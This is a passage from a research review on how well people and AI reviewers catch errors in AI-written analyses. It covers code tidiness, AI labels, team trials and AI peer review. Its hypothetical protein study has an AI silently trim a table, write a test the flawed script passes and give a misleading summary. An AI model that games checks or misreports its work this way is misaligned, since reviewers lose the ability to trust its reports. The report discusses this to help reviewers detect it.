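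| Version | Students | Errors found, out of 6 | Detection rate | False alarms per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 23 | 2.22 | 37% | 5.61 |
| Bad names | 22 | 2.32 | 39% | 4.73 |
| Bad layout | 19 | 1.79 | 30% | 4.74 |
| Bad names and layout | 24 | 1.63 | 27% | 6.96 |

Students with badly laid-out code found about 25% fewer errors than the others (*p* = 0.04), the opposite of what we would expect if tidiness hid errors. Bad names made no clear difference (*p* = 0.81). Students found 0.59 more errors on average in the tidy version than in the version with both bad layout and bad names, but this difference is less certain (95% interval about −0.1 to 1.3).

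The false alarms don't support the claim either. Students with both kinds of mess found fewer real errors and raised more false alarms than students with the tidy version. They raised 4.3 false alarms for each real error they found, compared with 2.5 in the tidy version. If mess had made them more suspicious, they would probably have reported more real errors too. But the pattern isn't consistent, because students with only one kind of mess raised fewer false alarms than those with tidy code.

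The instructions may explain part of the result. Albayrak and Davenport gave every student a checklist that also covered names and layout, so students with a messy version had ten extra faults to report, which took time away from the six errors that mattered. The researchers also didn't fully randomise the groups, because they seated students by course section.

The experiment is evidence that neat layout doesn't hide errors from beginners who are already looking for them, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of professionals. First-year students may never have learned that messy code is often wrong, in which case they couldn't use mess as a warning. Beginners also find code hard to read, so good layout may help them more than it would help an expert. And because the students had to inspect the whole program, the experiment couldn't show whether tidy code leads people to read less.

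Professionals also seem to benefit from readable code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes a test in which professional C# developers found a defect faster when variable names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. The researchers timed successful searches, so the result doesn't show directly that whole-word names help people find more errors.

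But finding errors faster helps when a reviewer has little time. In the simple search model used earlier, if better names cut the average time needed to find an error from 20 minutes to 16, a reviewer with 10 minutes would have a 46% chance of finding it, up from 39%.

Untidy code attracts attention. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers looked more often and for longer at code after the researchers had damaged its readability, its organisation or the reputation of its source. Among the readability and organisation faults, misused capital letters and badly placed or formed declarations drew the most attention. This helps a reviewer when the error is in the untidy line, but distracts them when it is elsewhere.

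*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites two other eye-tracking studies that suggest reviewers may miss some bugs in readable code because they look at it too briefly. In one, people spent less time looking at code with fewer layers of nested conditions. In the other, people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But a quick look may be enough for simple code, and people may look longer at faulty code because they have already noticed something.

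An experiment on complexity provides some evidence against the idea that easy-to-read code makes reviewers complacent. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code change. Participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. If easy reading made people complacent, we would expect them to accept more incorrect changes when the code was simple. Complex code isn't the same as messy code, though, since a neatly formatted script can still be hard to follow.

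### Comments and written explanations

Unlike layout, a comment or a summary can mislead by being false. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough for reviewers to notice an error, since the business users who judged marketing analyses missed many flaws that the explanations plainly described.

Khojah and colleagues observed how reviewers use a description attached to code. They showed 32 software practitioners Python files in which some passages were labeled with the name of an AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and switched between the prompt and the code to check whether the code met it. Seven treated it as documentation, usually reading it first to learn what the code was for. Two did both.

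Of these habits, comparing the code with the request can reveal that the AI answered the wrong question. Reading a description first to understand the code is riskier if the AI wrote the description, because the reviewer may see what it led them to expect. A reviewer who has just read "align the protein measurements with the outcomes" is less likely to ask why the code trimmed a table. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving reviewers the researcher's original request first, then the code, and the AI's summary last, though nobody appears to have tested this order.

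None of these studies varied how confident an explanation sounded, so the effect of tone on detection remains unknown. What an explanation includes probably matters more. Compare two sentences the AI could write about the same script:

- "The outcomes were aligned with the protein measurements."
- "I read the first line of the outcome file as column names, which left 399 outcomes, so I dropped the last patient."

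Both sentences sound certain, but the second gives a reviewer the information needed to find the error. Similarly, Gu and colleagues noticed that their analysts often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. Asking the AI to sound less sure would not have the same effect, because "The outcomes should now be aligned" is more modest than the first sentence but no more useful to a reviewer.

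### Knowing that an AI did the work

Reviewers who distrust AI code might check it so carefully that its polish doesn't matter. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. 65% said they trusted AI-written changes less at first than changes written by people, and 61% said they required more evidence for them. When still unsure about a change, 44% would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had.

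In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-made changes than human-made ones without further explanation, even when the code had passed its automatic checks. The gap was especially large for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, with 146 people rating the AI version lower and 21 rating it higher. The survey always asked about human changes first, and its question about AI changes mentioned additional human explanation, so the result probably exaggerates the difference.

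Khojah and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that what people say about their reviews doesn't always match what they do. Humans had written all the code in the experiment before ChatGPT existed. Some participants saw each labelled passage with the AI label and others saw it without, so any difference came from the label, not the code.

Participants spent longer looking at passages with the label. The difference was about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage and 5 seconds (33%) for six lines with nested conditions, but there was little difference for short, simple passages. Many participants also said that they read AI code more thoroughly. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which gets shorter when people read closely, was the same with and without the label.

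This doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file but didn't count how many anyone found, and they told participants that they wouldn't assess performance. The length of eye jumps is also only an indirect sign of thoroughness, since a reviewer who rereads a passage at the same pace may well notice something new.

Twelve of the 32 also applied different criteria to code they thought an AI had written. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. In an AI-run analysis, the more trusting reviewers could miss a faulty join because they were checking names. Distrust can also make odd code easier to notice. One game developer explained that oddly complicated code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but looks strange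 at once if an AI did.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram, Hong and colleagues had ten students judge six bug fixes for a program that draws charts, with each fix labelled at random as the work of a human programmer or an automatic repair tool. Students looked more at the code when a fix was labelled as human work, and more at the tests when it was labelled as the tool's. The labels had no detectable effect on accuracy or time, but only a very large effect would have been detectable with ten students.

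Shifting attention from the code to the tests could make a review worse when an AI wrote both. In the protein study, the AI might add a test that the protein data and the outcome data have the same number of rows. The script would pass despite its shifted labels, because the AI trimmed the table to make the lengths match.

The students also rated the fixes labeled as human-written as more readable and better in style, although the labels were assigned at random. So how clean code looks depends partly on who the reader thinks wrote it. This is a problem for any study that asks reviewers how clean code is and relates their answers to the errors they found.

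Other experiments with labels found small effects or none:

- Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review fixes for the same charting program, labelled as the work of a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior on $40. Students looked at different things depending on the label but performed no differently.
- An experiment by Huang and others, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine.
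- Singh and colleagues labelled the proposed changes as human or AI, and found no statistically supported effect on whether people made the right decision.
- Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 developers real code from GitHub's Copilot to check and repair, and told half of them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing the source increased some kinds of checking and improved performance.

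None of these experiments found that an AI label made reviewers miss more errors, and one found that it helped. A laboratory therefore has little reason to hide that an AI did an analysis. But the label doesn't replace telling reviewers what to check, because they seem to use much of the extra attention to look for longer in the same way.

Outside experiments, people may be less careful. Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely to accept its suggestions uncritically than programmers working in pairs were to accept each other's. However, they were writing code together, not reviewing a finished analysis. On GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the AI-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the level for human-written changes, about 14%. People may have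 learned to check, but the researchers warn that some trends in their data reverse under other reasonable choices of analysis.

### Comparing real AI code with human code

Experiments that change only the label leave out any real differences in the code. *CodeWars*, a pilot study by Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues of a teaching method of the same name, used samples that actually came from different sources. It gave 14 students at the University of Waikato five code samples and a list of three security flaws, and asked which flaws each sample contained. In the table, the middle column shows the average share of students who chose each flaw that was present, and the last column shows the same average for flaws that were absent.

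| Sample | Chose flaws that were present | Chose flaws that were absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all three flaws | 61.3% | None were absent |
| AI, two flaws | 61.5% | 53% |
| Human, two flaws | 54.5% | 37% |
| Human, two different flaws | 42.5% | 35% |
| Human, badly formatted, one flaw twice | 60% | 10% |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the Waikato students were better at finding flaws in AI code. This is doubtful because in the only AI sample where a flaw was absent (last column), 53% of students chose that flaw anyway. They may have reported more flaws in AI code whether or not the flaws were there.

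The badly formatted sample had the best combination of hits and false alarms, which is consistent with the claim about untidiness. But it contained the same flaw twice and no others, which may have made it easier to review. The flaws in the AI samples also weren't natural errors, because the researchers had asked Google's Gemini to embed them. Because there were so few students and each sample had different flaws, the results can't show that either the source or the formatting made the difference.

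At Cardiff University, 18 students rated how many security errors three code samples had, from 1 for none to 5 for a lot. Another student's code got 3.33, code by the AI model DeepSeek 2.43, and an expert's secure code 2.66. The raters described the student's code as messier and also suspected it most, though it seems to have had obvious flaws too. But neater code did not always get more trust. They rated the expert's code slightly worse than the AI's, even though the expert's looked neatest and the AI's had real gaps, such as no limit on failed logins.

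The Cardiff students also took tidiness as a sign that an AI had written the code. Ten attributed the expert's code to an AI, and twelve attributed the AI's code to a person, partly because it looked a little untidy. Someone who checked only the code that looked AI-written would have checked the expert's code instead of the AI's.

Records from ordinary work offer another test, because if reviewers let more faulty code through when an AI wrote it, developers should have to fix that code more often afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company, changes labelled as AI-written were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same developer 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But they were also followed by a new feature 4.8 points more often. The developers seem to have been busier overall, so the extra fixes are not a clear sign of extra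 faults.

This is weak evidence about hidden errors, because people fix only the errors they find. If clean code had hidden an error completely, the change would look like a success. Errors are even more likely to go unnoticed in a data analysis, where a wrong figure doesn't make anything crash.

### Whether AI code really is cleaner

The claim also assumes that AI code is tidier than the code people write, and the evidence on this conflicts. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 changes on GitHub that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that didn't. The AI changes had more than three times as many readability problems, 2.66 times as many formatting problems and nearly twice as many naming inconsistencies. They also had 75% more logic and correctness errors. If these figures are right, a reviewer who treats untidiness as a warning sign will find more warning signs in AI code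 than in human code.

CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, so it benefits if people worry about AI code. It also had to guess whether a person or AI wrote each change, and some of the changes it counted as human may have been partly AI-written.

The report adds that AI code often looks consistent but breaks a project's conventions for naming and structure. A script can therefore look clean to a newcomer but messy to someone who has worked on the project for years. A hospital researcher's one-off analysis rarely has such conventions, so the AI's code may look clean to everyone who reads it.

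*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable result for AI. It used SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, to compare GPT-4o's solutions to programming puzzles with people's. SonarQube flagged fewer bugs in the AI's solutions and estimated that they would take less work to fix. The paper also cites a comparison in which ChatGPT's Java code was cleaner and had more consistent names than recommendations from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

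But GPT-4o's solutions worked less often than the human ones. Even when the prompt included human solutions to the same puzzle, only 86% of its answers passed the tests on the first try. Its code scored better in an automated scan but was wrong more often, which fits the claim that clean code can hide errors. Newer models would solve most of these puzzles, so the gap in correctness has probably closed, and it may never have applied to data analysis.

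The two comparisons used different kinds of human code. One used code from established open-source projects, which have shared conventions and people who enforce them. The other used puzzle solutions, which their writers had little reason to tidy. A researcher's analysis script is probably closer to the puzzle solutions. If so, AI-run analyses will usually look tidier than the human ones they replace, and reviewers who have learned to distrust messy scripts will find that habit less useful.

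### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have put the same error into clean and messy versions of a data analysis and compared how many reviewers found it in each. The protein study shows how someone could do this.

The researchers would start with a script that already contains its five errors and make two versions with the same commands in the same order. The clean version would have a regular layout, descriptive names and a comment above each step, while the messy one would have uneven spacing, names like `d2` and no comments. The researchers would run both to confirm that they produce identical tables and charts, and give every reviewer the same written summary. They would also need a clean and a messy copy without errors to measure false alarms.

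The mess has to be spread evenly over the script. In the messy lines at the start of this section, the note "fix??" is right next to the error, so it could lead a reviewer there. Real scripts may contain such hints, which may be part of why experienced reviewers distrust mess. A second messy version could keep the hints to measure how much they help.

Reviewers should be people who check analyses for a living. The researchers should ask them only for errors that could change a number or a conclusion, since asking for style faults too would repeat the problem in the student experiment. Reviewers should decide when to stop, and the researchers should record how long each reviewer spent and which files they opened. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

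| Clean version compared with messy version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less time, fewer errors found | Clean code makes reviewers relax |
| Same time, fewer errors found | Clean code makes errors harder to see |
| Same time, more errors found | Readable code frees attention for the logic |
| Fewer errors found, but also fewer false alarms | Mess makes reviewers report more of everything |

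The researchers should compare detection rates separately for each type of error. Good layout may help most with mechanical errors, because a reader can compare one line with the next. It may not help reviewers notice that the analysis drops the 30 patients with incomplete forms, because the line that removes them looks harmless in either version.

The experiment would need about 340 results per version to detect a difference like the one between 37% and 27% in the student experiment, according to the formula for comparing two detection rates. If each reviewer checks one analysis with five errors, and the same reviewer's results have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1.4 to 476 results, or 96 reviewers per version. The experiment would need fewer reviewers if each one checked a clean version of one study and a messy version of another, because each person's skill would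 affect both results. Half the reviewers would get the protein study clean and the other study messy, and the rest would get the reverse.

The same design could test explanations. Some reviewers would get a confident summary, some a hedged one, and some a summary that states each assumption the AI made. All three should be accurate, so that only their wording and detail differ. To test the effect of a false comment, the researchers would include the line about aligning the rows in one copy and leave it out of another.

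This experiment would still not test the strongest argument, which is about how people choose which scripts to check. To test that, the researchers could give each reviewer ten short analyses and enough time to check five. In one set, the messy analyses would contain most of the errors, as they might when people write them. In the other, all ten would be tidy. Reviewers who look for messy analyses to check would find fewer faulty ones in the tidy set. Reviewers who choose by what is at stake, or by whether the number of patients matches the original data, should do about equally well with both sets.

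## What AI reviewers catch that people miss, and the reverse

An AI reviewer can read all ten analyses when a person has time to check only five. How much this helps depends on which errors the AI finds. Suppose a person and an AI each find 60 of 100 errors. After both reviews, 40 errors remain if they found the same ones, but none remain if the AI's 60 include all 40 that the person missed.

A proper comparison of human and AI reviewers gives both the same material with the same known errors, and few researchers have done this. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid contractors did. Contractors who worked with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. The closest test on data analyses is a randomised trial, also from 2024. Most other studies either tested AI reviewers without people or compared people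 and AI on papers whose errors nobody had listed.

### A trial with and without ChatGPT

Some of the researchers who looked for coding errors in 110 published articles also ran a trial. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team got a published social science study with coding errors that the trial's lead authors knew about but had not made public. The errors included bad merges, wrongly defined variables, and control variables that differed from those in the article.

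The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few main results, look for errors and propose two more checks of the findings. The human-only teams could not use AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were trusted not to read the article, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
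| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the conclusion, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, the researchers found that AI-assisted teams caught 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74). Chance could easily explain the differences in how many minor errors teams caught.

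The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams varied by type of error. Both found the same number of errors in preparing the data, such as a bad merge. Human-only teams found about 0.6 more errors per team in the statistical analysis (*p* = 0.07) and 0.3 more transcription errors, such as a lost minus sign (*p* = 0.32). If ChatGPT made people worse at finding errors, it probably did so when they were checking the statistical model rather than the data.

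Another measure, the share of known errors found, makes AI assistance look less harmful. On average, teams missed 85% of the errors that the lead authors knew about. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams found roughly 22% of these errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The four-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could be due to chance. The two measures may disagree because a few human-only teams found many major errors, which raises an average count more than an average share. The standard deviation of the human-only teams' counts was 2.6, well above the mean of 1.70.

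The trial doesn't show why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied too much on ChatGPT, but the teams that used it most found slightly more errors than those that used it least. That difference could be chance. Teams without AI may also have tried harder because they had to do all the work themselves. AI-assisted teams did not report more false errors than teams without AI.

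The teams used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python, while the studies' own code was in R or Stata. The AI-led result is therefore weak evidence about current agents that can open every file in a project. The human-only result is less likely to become outdated. The human-only teams knew they were looking for errors, and they found about a fifth of them in a day that also included two other tasks.

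### Criticisms that only one side makes

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could read a paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed 82 manuscripts that *Nature* and its sister journals later published. Forty-five scientists from matching fields rated 2,960 criticisms made by the agents and the journals' reviewers.

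Without a list of known errors, the study can't give detection rates, but it can show how often people and AI made the same criticism:

| Criticisms | Also made by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer's | Another human reviewer | 26% |
| One human reviewer's | One AI reviewer | 27% |
| Human reviewers' | At least one of three AI reviewers | 46% |
| Human reviewers' best | At least one of three AI reviewers | 59% |
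| AI reviewers' | At least one human reviewer | 74% |

About 41% of the criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported came only from people, so replacing the human reviewers with three AI reviewers would have lost them. Among the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% were ones no human reviewer had made. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, close to the 84% for AI criticisms that people had also made, but rated fewer of them highly significant.

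The share of criticisms that came only from people is partly a result of the study's limit of five per AI reviewer. Human reviewers made about nine on average. When Kim and colleagues later raised the limit to fifteen, GPT-5.4 made 42% of the strong human criticisms, up from 27%, but still missed more than half.

The three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same point only 46% of the time. So if an AI reviewer of the protein study complains about the join, a person should open the joined table even if the specific complaint is wrong.

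The AI reviewers were also wrong more often than each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The scientists judged that 92% of the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated human reviewers.

The analysis of overlap doesn't sort the human-only criticisms by type. The scientists' written comments give a better idea of what AI adds. They most often praised AI reviewers for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), such as noticing that observations were not independent or that a validation set was missing. They also praised AI reviewers for inspecting the code (28 comments), which sometimes exposed bugs or data leakage that weren't apparent from the text. One expert was impressed that an agent had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes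 so long.

These are counts of comments, so they don't show how often AI reviewers find such errors. But an AI with this knowledge could plausibly catch the repeat admissions or the early choice of proteins when a clinician reviewing alone would miss them.

### Numbers and formulas

AI reviewers do best on errors they can find by comparing or recalculating material they are given. The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, which uses 30 papers with planted errors, measures detection by error type and by how obvious each error is. The table gives the average share of errors that AI reviewers found, excluding two small models that found almost none.

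| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |

A subtle numerical error might be a ratio given as 0.35 in the abstract and 0.34 in the body. A clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to 115. The best systems found 91% of the numerical errors in both fields.

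The benchmark can't show that AI is better than people at this, because no people reviewed these papers, and the spreadsheet experiments, in which people found about 60% of planted errors, used different material. But people tend to miss slips because comparing every number or symbol is tedious, and a program can check the last page as thoroughly as the first.

More direct evidence shows that AI finds mistakes people have let through. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* examined published machine-learning papers, which had already passed peer review. People checked 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). One paper, for example, said a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, though, and people classed only 86 as potentially serious. Peer reviewers may have noticed some of the minor ones and not thought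 them worth mentioning.

The same checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes the researchers planted. It found 67% of those in formulas, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in text and 54% in cross-references. With so few mistakes of each type, these differences are too small to rely on.

An AI reviewer may not do the calculations unless someone tells it to. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or long instructions on what to check and how. With the short request, it wrote no scripts and found 42% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 91%. So for the protein study, "Count the distinct patients before and after every step" is likely to work better than "Review this analysis".

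A prompt that only names the kinds of error to look for can produce more false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the astrophysics papers without tools, a 471-word prompt naming four kinds of error raised its detection rate from 37% to 53%, but the share of its comments on clean papers that were clearly false rose from 1% to 19%. With the long instructions, the detection rate was the same and only 5% of those comments were clearly false. The long instructions didn't reduce false alarms in the same way on the machine-learning papers.

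AI reviewers' complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. A reviewer should rework a formula by hand, or test it with simple numbers, before accepting an AI's correction.

### Knowledge from outside the analysis

Citation errors were by far the hardest type for the AI reviewers in astrophysics to catch. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell that it misquotes another one, just as a reviewer who reads only the protein script can't tell that "readmitted" includes planned chemotherapy. The BMJ's human reviewers also had trouble with errors of context, so people and AI share this weakness.

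Giving an AI access to the missing information may not be enough. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, even with the long instructions. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, downloads cited papers as a fixed step. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and the other systems each found at most 27%.

In machine learning, the best general models did as well as Skepthical even though they didn't open the cited papers. The researchers think this is partly because the models had already learned that literature better in training. If so, an AI reviewer will have learned the conventions that thousands of papers describe, but not what one hospital's staff mean by a column name. A laboratory should give the reviewer the hospital's data guide and require it to quote the definition of each important variable.

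It is harder to give an AI reviewer experience of a field. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing, but explained that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. In another 46 comments, the scientists objected to criticisms that were too harsh or asked for work beyond the paper's scope.

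These complaints are mostly that the AI misjudged the severity of errors, not that it missed them. But a researcher new to the field could waste days on a minor criticism before addressing a serious one. The AI reviewer of the agents' research papers had the same weakness.

### Omissions

Litvak's test suggests that AI reviewers, like people, have trouble noticing missing information. The best of the eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in the psychology papers, and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

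In one of these papers, the preregistration details and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions had been deleted. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several measures and reported the one that worked. None of the AI systems flagged the omission. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would have, but the test didn't include any. Journのals' reviewers questioned few of the gaps in medical trial papers, so many people would probably have missed the deletion too.

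AI reviewers may have shown the same weakness with the "general" errors in the astrophysics and machine-learning papers, where they found fewer of the clear errors than of the subtle ones. The subtle errors were mostly things like typos, while some of the clear ones were claims about evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. To catch such a claim, a reviewer has to look for the evidence and notice that it isn't there.

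AI reviewers also report omissions that don't exist. In 37 comments, the scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature*-family papers complained that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in its pollution data, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to agents losing details when they fill their context window and summarise what they have read.

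As with people, it is safer to ask an AI for specific figures, such as the number of patients in the hospital's file and in the final model, than to ask whether the protein report leaves anything out.

### Whether to add a person or another AI

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeated each other more often than human reviewers did, which matters to a laboratory considering a second AI reviewer. They compared criticisms in pairs, one from each of two reviews of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI and in 3% when both were human.

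Part of that difference comes from the length of the reviews. Suppose a quarter of each reviewer's criticisms have a match in the other review. Two reviews of nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, of which about two match, or 3%. Two reviews of four criticisms each form 16 pairs, of which one matches, or 6%. Shorter reviews could therefore double the figure, but they can't explain a rise to 21%, so the AI reviewers did repeat one another more.

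However, all three had the same instructions and tools. In the astrophysics test, Skepthical and Claude Code used different methods, and they agreed on which number and citation errors to report hardly more often than chance (correlation 0.04). Litvak found that running the same model three times exposed no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the total from 71 to 93. A laboratory that wants a second AI review should therefore use a different system, preferably one with a different method.

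The main drawback of combining many systems is the time people spend reading the results. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per psychology paper, but the eleven systems together wrote 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates.

A laboratory can find out what an AI adds for its own staff by giving both the same analyses with planted errors. The person and the AI should work separately, because otherwise the person may look only where the AI has pointed. Suppose the results look like this, with invented numbers:

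| Type | Planted | Person found | AI found | Both found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 20 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 18 |
| Conceptual | 20 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The AI found more mechanical and conceptual errors than the person did. It caught six mechanical errors that the person had missed, but only three conceptual ones. If a statistician reviewed the same analyses and caught five conceptual errors that the person had missed, the laboratory would do better to use the AI to check for mechanical errors and have the statistician check the question, the design and the model.
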